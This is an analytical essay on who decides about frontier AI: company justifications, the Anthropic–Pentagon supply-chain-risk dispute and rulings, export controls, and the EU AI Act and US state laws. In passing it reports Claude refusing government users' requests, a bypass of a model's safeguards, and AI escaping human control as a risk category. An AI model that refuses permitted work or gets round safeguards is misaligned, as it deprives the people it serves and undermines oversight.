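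Beck's account fits frontier AI companies worst on its fifth condition, that decision-makers treat the social effects of their work as side effects. The businessmen he described denied responsibility for those effects, whereas the heads of frontier AI companies often talk about the social effects of their work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Ten months later he wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and asked Congress for laws to constrain them. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

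Some of this may be for show. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the danger to human survival only briefly, and that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, the process Amodei wants to slow down. A company that asks for a law may also try to shape it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a leaked draft of a bill by the company would have overridden much state law. Not everyone in these companies thinks in terms of policy. Diez cites Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee who asked for the next quarter's research plan when he arrived and was told there wasn't one, though OpenAI later introduced one. Researchers who follow whatever looks promising may still change society without meaning to, like the geneticist in Beck's clinic.

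Still, Beck's account doesn't fit frontier AI companies. He thought companies could do as they liked because nobody regarded their decisions as political, but these companies call their own decisions political and go on making them. Executives who spend years publicly describing the social effects of their product also can't be treating those effects as an afterthought, even if they exaggerate their concern.

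They therefore need a different justification from the old faith in progress. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also argues that a careful leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His argument keeps part of the old belief in technical necessity. In January he had called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", and if it is inevitable, nobody has to answer for whether it happens, only for how. Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this is a bad trade-off if even the most careful company isn't careful enough.

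The argument justifies a company's power by comparing the company with whoever would otherwise hold that power, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone's consent. The company also decides whether it is still the more responsible choice. By the test set out earlier, frontier AI companies practise subpolitics. They clearly meet the second condition, and they meet the first for most of their decisions apart from timing. These are the two essential conditions. The companies don't meet the fifth, but that gives them no better claim to decide. Unlike a bank that installed cash machines, Anthropic and OpenAI can't plausibly say that they never set out to change how people live.

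## What happens when a government rejects a company's terms?

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, use Claude for every lawful purpose. Most customers who dislike a company's usage policy can only switch to another supplier, but a government can also penalise the company. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the US government did so lawfully.

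### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, is the fullest record of what followed. She found that the department hadn't treated these terms as a security risk at first, and had cleared Anthropic for top secret work while the limits were in force.

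In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

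Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Trump announced his ban the next afternoon, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received them, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

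OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, and Sam Altman said the department shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its belief in human responsibility for the use of force. The agreement relied largely on existing law and policy to protect those principles, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that the law might allow. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier.

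### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which companies must challenge in separate courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a three-judge appeals panel declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. The panel upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

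| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference does the law cover? | That of "an adversary" (2011 law) | That of "any person" (2018 law) |
| What danger did Claude pose? | No more than any other AI model whose workings are opaque | It might not perform as the military needed |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism, which violated free speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
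| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough |

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also read the facts differently. The Washington majority stressed that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The refusals in the record before her came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that he didn't object to the operation.

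The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company can't see, alter or switch off a model once the department is running it. The government later argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The department tests each version before using it, so secret sabotage seems unlikely. A model unexpectedly refusing an order is a more reasonable worry, though it applies to every company that trains its models to refuse some requests.

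Nobody in either case disputed that the department could buy from another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts this in its opening lines and objects only to the use of an anti-sabotage law. The judges therefore had to decide how severely a government may treat a supplier that refuses it, and they did not decide who should set the limits on military AI.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision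 by late November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is close to Beck's complaint about subpolitics, except that a member of the government is making it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gives the argument in more detail. Terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, so whoever interprets them has real power, and democracies normally give that power to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier had its own restrictions, an operation might satisfy one company's policy and breach another's. A supplier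 that can suspend its service during a crisis also has leverage over the state.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier selling the military something its missions depend on and then keeping control over lawful uses of it. The distinction is fair, but it isn't clear that Anthropic kept such control. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. But Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, which the department had accepted in earlier contracts.

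The larger weakness in the department's position is the word "lawful". The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive the department wrote for itself. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can change it without a vote. So a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is partly agreeing to whatever the department allows itself to do.

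Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued mainly that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Companies in other fields also refuse to supply legal activities. In 2011 the Danish drug maker Lundbeck restricted sales of a sedative to stop American prisons from using it in executions.

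Amodei's argument about weapons is strong, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customers how its product fails. On surveillance, he said that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but it is a view about what the law ought to be. Anthropic was proposing to fill that gap in the law by contract, on behalf of people who had never chosen it to protect them. A company can also abandon its principles, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in the same month that it stood firm against Hegseth.

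The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, has argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to a negotiation between the Pentagon and a supplier. A statute would bind every company and the next administration, which would deal with Fried's worry about conflicting policies. Congress might permit uses that Anthropic thinks unsafe, and it would struggle to monitor secret ones. But its members would have to vote on the rules, and voters could hold them responsible.

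When the parties went to court, Congress had set no specific limit on either of the disputed uses of AI. It had passed the two procurement laws to guard against sabotage. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, traces the older one to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service got into military networks through an infected USB drive. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, but not to get its approval. Hegseth wrote to the relevant committees about the designation but did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Just Security urged congressional overseers to take the abuse of this power seriously. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict autonomous killing and domestic surveillance with AI.

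### Does the state keep its monopoly?

If Beck was right that the state keeps its monopoly over foreign and military policy, a company's deployment terms shouldn't be able to restrict an army.

The dispute mostly supports him on authority. Anthropic could write its two prohibitions into a contract but had no technical way to enforce them, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. The department could end the contract when it no longer wanted it. Even Anthropic's victory in California didn't oblige the military to use Claude.

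Beck's claim fits less well with the means of making war. The American government built the atomic bomb in its own laboratories, with scientists it had hired for the purpose. Private companies train frontier AI models mainly for civilian customers, and the armed forces adapt them. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and his department allowed itself 180 days to remove it. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model. A few companies therefore have a good deal of influence over the tools available to the government in war, though it still decides when to fight.

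The department could reject Anthropic's terms because OpenAI and others were willing to replace it. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the military more than it changed what the military could do, so it made little difference by the first of the five conditions. If every frontier AI company had insisted on the same two prohibitions, the department would have had to accept them, use something worse or compel a company to work for it. The department's monopoly therefore depended partly on competition between suppliers, which Beck didn't consider.

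The case also complicates Beck's distinction between two kinds of subpolitics, because a company can apparently practice both at once. Anthropic used a commercial contract, the ordinary tool of techno-economic subpolitics, to restrain the state's surveillance of its citizens, which is the kind of check Beck expected from protest groups and courts.

### Control that stops at the executive

Hegseth tried to take a decision away from a company and give it to his own department. The same thing happened in June, after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version, Fable 5, on the 9th. Fried recounts that three days later the government used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

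The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* links the order to a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The government published no evidence about this method. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision together. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and let the government see future models before release. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved partners.

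These episodes are exceptions to the rule that companies decide when to release their models. Congress's only part in them was passing the export laws. An executive order of 2 June had already dealt with early access, but accounts differ on how binding it was. Fried writes that it requires companies to give the government access before release, while The Cairo Review describes a voluntary 30-day scheme and says the order rejects licensing. The Cairo Review's account is more specific and probably right. The difference may not matter much in practice, because several executives reportedly believe the government expects early access whatever the order says.

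A president has a better claim than a company's chief executive to make these decisions, since voters elected him. But an election gives only a very general mandate, and these decisions were made without a debate or published reasons. At Kalkar, German officials settled only the details, because parliament had already voted to allow nuclear power. The American executive branch decided whether to restrict Fable 5 and on what terms to release it again.

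Diplomacy moves decisions even further from legislatures. The American and Chinese governments considered a dialogue on frontier AI at a summit in Beijing in May, mainly because of Mythos. They agreed to one in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

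Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Joe Biden wanted humans to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

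If Bessent's description is accurate, Trump agreed with a rival power to something close to one of the limits that Hegseth had refused to accept from a supplier. The two limits aren't identical, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without approving each attack. Without a text, outsiders can't tell what the promise covers or when someone has broken it. A treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and senators could have asked what "involved" meant.

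### Would nationalisation put the decision to a vote?

If frontier AI matters so much to national security, a government might take over the companies that build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization" of artificial superintelligence. In June Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and his administration already owned part of the chipmaker Intel.

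The Cairo Review expects a more gradual process, which it calls "soft nationalization". The government first demands information through tests and reports. It then makes some training runs or releases conditional on its approval, and later ties companies to the state through classified work and priority access to chips and power. The companies stay in private hands throughout. An outright takeover becomes likely only after a shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model so dangerous that its own developer says it can't be released. The demands for information are well under way, and the restriction of Fable 5 was an early example of the government requiring its approval.

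There are good practical arguments against a takeover. It would raise difficult questions about compensation and ownership, and the best researchers might leave. China's government could seize a company far more easily than the American government could, yet it has mostly preferred to steer private firms through registration rules, procurement and access to computing power. It needs their engineers to stay and keep experimenting, which limits what it can achieve by giving orders.

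Ownership matters less to Beck's question than who gets to decide. A nationalised laboratory that answered only to the president would leave Congress as uninvolved as it was in June. But outright seizure is the one form of control for which a president would probably need Congress's approval first. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorised it. Anthropic relied on that case in California to argue that Trump had no authority to order its products out of every agency. This was one of the few points Anthropic lost. Lin found that it hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers. A president can therefore achieve a good deal through purchasing and export rules without a vote in Congress.

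### How companies and governments strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that power over AI need not belong solely to companies or solely to the state. They sort dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds, according to which side is acting and whether its action strengthens or weakens the other. They divide the means into political, economic and technical, and illustrate the framework with cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia.

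All four kinds appear in Anthropic's dealings with the American government between 2024 and 2026. The department strengthened Anthropic with a large contract and a security clearance, then weakened it with the designation. Anthropic gave intelligence agencies a new tool and later let government partners use Mythos to look for weaknesses in important software, but it refused to allow two uses that the department wanted. The most hostile weeks overlapped with negotiations for a new contract, which suggests that both sides could still gain from a deal. The ban also helped OpenAI, so a government can strengthen one company by punishing another.

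The framework classifies events better than it explains them. It doesn't predict when cooperation will give way to conflict, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a company meant to weaken a state. They also treat the state as a single actor, which hides the difference between the executive and the legislature. For example, officials didn't need a vote in Congress to make their deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's reported promise of early access to its future models gave them more influence over releases, and Anthropic got its products back on the market.

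## Which decisions have AI laws taken back?

The AI laws passed by the European Union, California, New York and Illinois still let a company train and release a frontier model without a public body's approval. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025. New York's governor signed one that December and a revised version in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The EU forbids some uses of AI, and its officials can order a company to withdraw a model after release. The three state laws mainly require companies to write safety rules, follow them and publish information.

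### Four ways to move a decision

A law can do four things to a company's decision. The list starts with the one that takes most away.

1. Forbid something. The legislature has then made the decision itself, as Germany's did when it made it a crime to transfer one woman's unfertilised egg to another.
2. Require permission. The company proposes and a public body can refuse, as with a British IVF clinic's licence.
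3. Require the company to write its own rules and follow them. The company chooses what the rules contain, but the state can punish it for breaking them.
4. Require disclosure. The company decides as before but has to tell the authorities or the public, as cosmetics makers in the EU do when they use nanomaterials.

This scale ranks laws by the kind of control they impose and doesn't account for how much they cover. A ban on one sort of app may change less than a reporting duty that covers every frontier model. Some laws fall between two steps. For example, a legislature can write detailed requirements but let companies declare their own compliance, which is stricter than letting companies write the rules but weaker than requiring a licence.

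### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. For example, companies may not sell or use AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, or that scores people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans limit a company's deployment terms, because its usage policy cannot permit the banned practices in the EU. They have little effect on which models companies build, since the same general-purpose model can serve legal and illegal uses.

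The EU extended the list in 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments in force since 27 July. It bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that create child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. "Nudification" apps digitally undress people in photographs. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the first ban resulted from a scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. So the legislature did act, but after the harm had become public, much as Beck would have expected.

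An app sold for this purpose is now illegal. The company behind an ordinary image generator breaks the law if it hasn't installed reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the forbidden purpose.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests safeguards such as training a model to refuse or filtering its output. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The legislature therefore decided what a product must not produce, while companies still decide whether to build that ability and make the first choice of how to block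 the banned images. Even so, none of the American state laws limits a model's behaviour as directly.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers must document their models for the authorities and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

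Article 55 doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or how much protection each one needs. Companies decide both in their safety frameworks, so the article mostly requires them to write and follow their own rules. Unlike the American laws, though, the AI Act lets officials overrule those decisions. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

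The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. New disclosure rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled.

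The Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles a product recall more than a licence, because a company can sell its model until the Commission objects. The objection may come too late if criminals have already used the model, or if anyone could download a copy. The power may still influence companies before release, because few would want to lose the European market a month after launch.

The Act regulates decisions inside the laboratory much less. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Anthropic's delay of November 2026 would have been the company's own choice in Europe too. Article 2 also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the Act wouldn't have settled the dispute over Claude and the Pentagon.

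The AI Office could already supervise AI systems developed by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Omnibus made it the only supervisor of these systems, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. The amended Article 75 also puts the Office in charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 75a, the Office can demand information from a company, inspect its premises and charge it for the cost of dealing with a violation. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

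These powers move decisions from companies to an executive body. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the rules, but officials decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The German constitutional court accepted a similar arrangement in the Kalkar case, except that German officials had to license the reactor before it could run.

### The duties the EU postponed

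The AI Act comes closest to requiring permission in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The legislature itself wrote the basic requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone systems, the maker checks its own compliance. An independent body must approve some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need an outside inspection, before they go on sale. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of these approvals for the systems it supervises, although accredited private bodies will carry out the assessments.

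None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Omnibus took effect six days before the first deadline. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards weren't ready and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

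The Omnibus didn't suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The delay therefore affects frontier AI companies mainly when they sell products for high-risk uses. It matters more to job applicants and patients, who will wait longer for the only part of the Act that lets an outside body stop a product before anyone uses it.

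### Three American states

The three state laws share much of their wording. They all cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped human control. Putting thousands of people out of work, the kind of change Beck wrote about, does not meet this definition.

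*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, protection against theft and the use of models inside the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. The law did not require the company to keep that promise.

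The other duties in SB 53 concern disclosure. When a company releases a model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

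The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also says that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement counts as disclosure on the scale, though it resembles a licence, because the Act gives the regulator no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The statement contains only names, addresses, contact details and major owners, and a company listed on the stock exchange has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, if it has any.

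A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and write regulations for it. The office can consider requiring further reports, such as on what a company did after an incident. This lets officials ask for more information as the technology changes, without another vote, but the law gives them no explicit authority to set danger thresholds.

Illinois added a yearly independent audit. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027. From 2028 they must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.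 Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits test companies against their own standards. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, but the audit would catch a company that published a strict framework and ignored it, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of discovering. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that few auditors will qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

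### What the legislatures dropped

Earlier bills in California and New York would have gone further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then set up a working group that provided the basis for SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition in June 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. The final text does not include the prohibition.

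That clause would have put both laws at the top of the scale. A company would still have judged its own model first, but the state's attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. Under the final laws, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company violates its own framework, but not if it releases a dangerous model that the framework allowed.

New York also reduced its penalties. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version lowered them to $1 million and $3 million. The state also dropped the independent audits that earlier drafts had required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included an audit requirement in its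 own bill a few months later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Illinois House passed that bill unanimously, which suggests that legislators don't necessarily resist stronger rules.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could override state AI laws by passing a federal one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The White House then tried to override them by executive order, mainly through Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to the IAPP. A president can't repeal a state's law by order, so the plan depended on judges agreeing with the government or on states giving way, but New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act after the order.

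By late 2026 all three laws were still law. SB 53 was in force, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the three states have created "essentially a national framework". That description is reasonable because a company that sells its model across the country can't easily avoid California, New York and Illinois.

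It also weakens the federal government's main argument, that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies. The three states' definitions are nearly identical, and one safety framework can probably satisfy all three. The deadlines for incident reports do differ, though, and Wiley's lawyers think New York has added to the patchwork.

The states have also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency. All three laws let regulators accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they include comparable independent audits. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, which falls well short of that requirement.

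The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would go much further than any of the state laws. According to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

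This proposal belongs at the top of the scale, and it would take away the decision whether to train a model, which existing laws leave to companies. But nobody has built a superintelligent system, so much would depend on how Congress defined the precursor traits and who applied the definition. If the new department applied it, its officials would decide in practice which models were illegal.

### Who decides now?

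The table shows who makes the main decisions about frontier models under each law, including duties that start in 2027 or 2028.

| Decision | EU AI Act, as amended | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to train | Company; must notify the Commission of models above the threshold | Company | Company, after filing a statement | Company, after filing a statement |
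| Whether and when to release | Company; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Company; must publish a report | Company; must publish a report | Company; must publish a report |
| Permitted uses | Legislature for banned uses, company for the rest | Company; must publish restrictions | Company; must publish restrictions | Company; must publish restrictions |
| How the model behaves | Company, apart from rules on labelling and on sexual images | Company | Company | Company |
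| Danger thresholds | Company; the Commission can require it to reduce a serious risk | Company | Company | Company |
| Whether to report incidents | Legislature: without undue delay | Legislature: within 15 days | Legislature: within 72 hours | Legislature: within 72 hours |
| Whether to have an audit | The Commission can evaluate the model itself | Company | Company | Legislature requires it; company chooses the auditor |

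The states have completely taken over one decision, whether a company may keep a serious incident to itself. Illinois has also taken over whether a company has an audit. The EU has some influence over every decision in the table, usually because the Commission can step in later.

### What a violation costs

The size of a penalty also affects who decides, because a company that can easily afford the fine can still choose to break the rule. The RAISE Act applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the earlier maximum was $10 million, or 2 per cent.

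Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, the maximum fine for banned practices is 7 per cent or €35 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
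| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | At least 3% |
| EU, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | At least 7% |

Even for the smallest company that New York's main duties cover, the EU's maximum penalty is at least 15 times New York's for a first violation, and the gap widens as revenue grows. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk $1.5 billion in the EU but only $1 million for a first violation in New York, or 0.002 per cent of its revenue. New York's separate penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

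These figures are maximums, and regulators often impose less. But a company could commit several violations at once, and all three state laws leave other legal claims open, so the victims of an accident could still sue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than the fine. Even so, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a large developer that expected to gain a few weeks on its rivals by skipping a promised test.

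### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models for four months, and the ban on nudification apps had applied for a few days. When enforcement began, the Commission announced channels for complaints and appointed a scientific adviser, but named no company under investigation. It also warned that effective enforcement would depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

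California has had longer to collect incident reports, but the public can't tell how many companies have filed there because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary, without company names, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, but it will also make it hard for voters to judge whether the law works.

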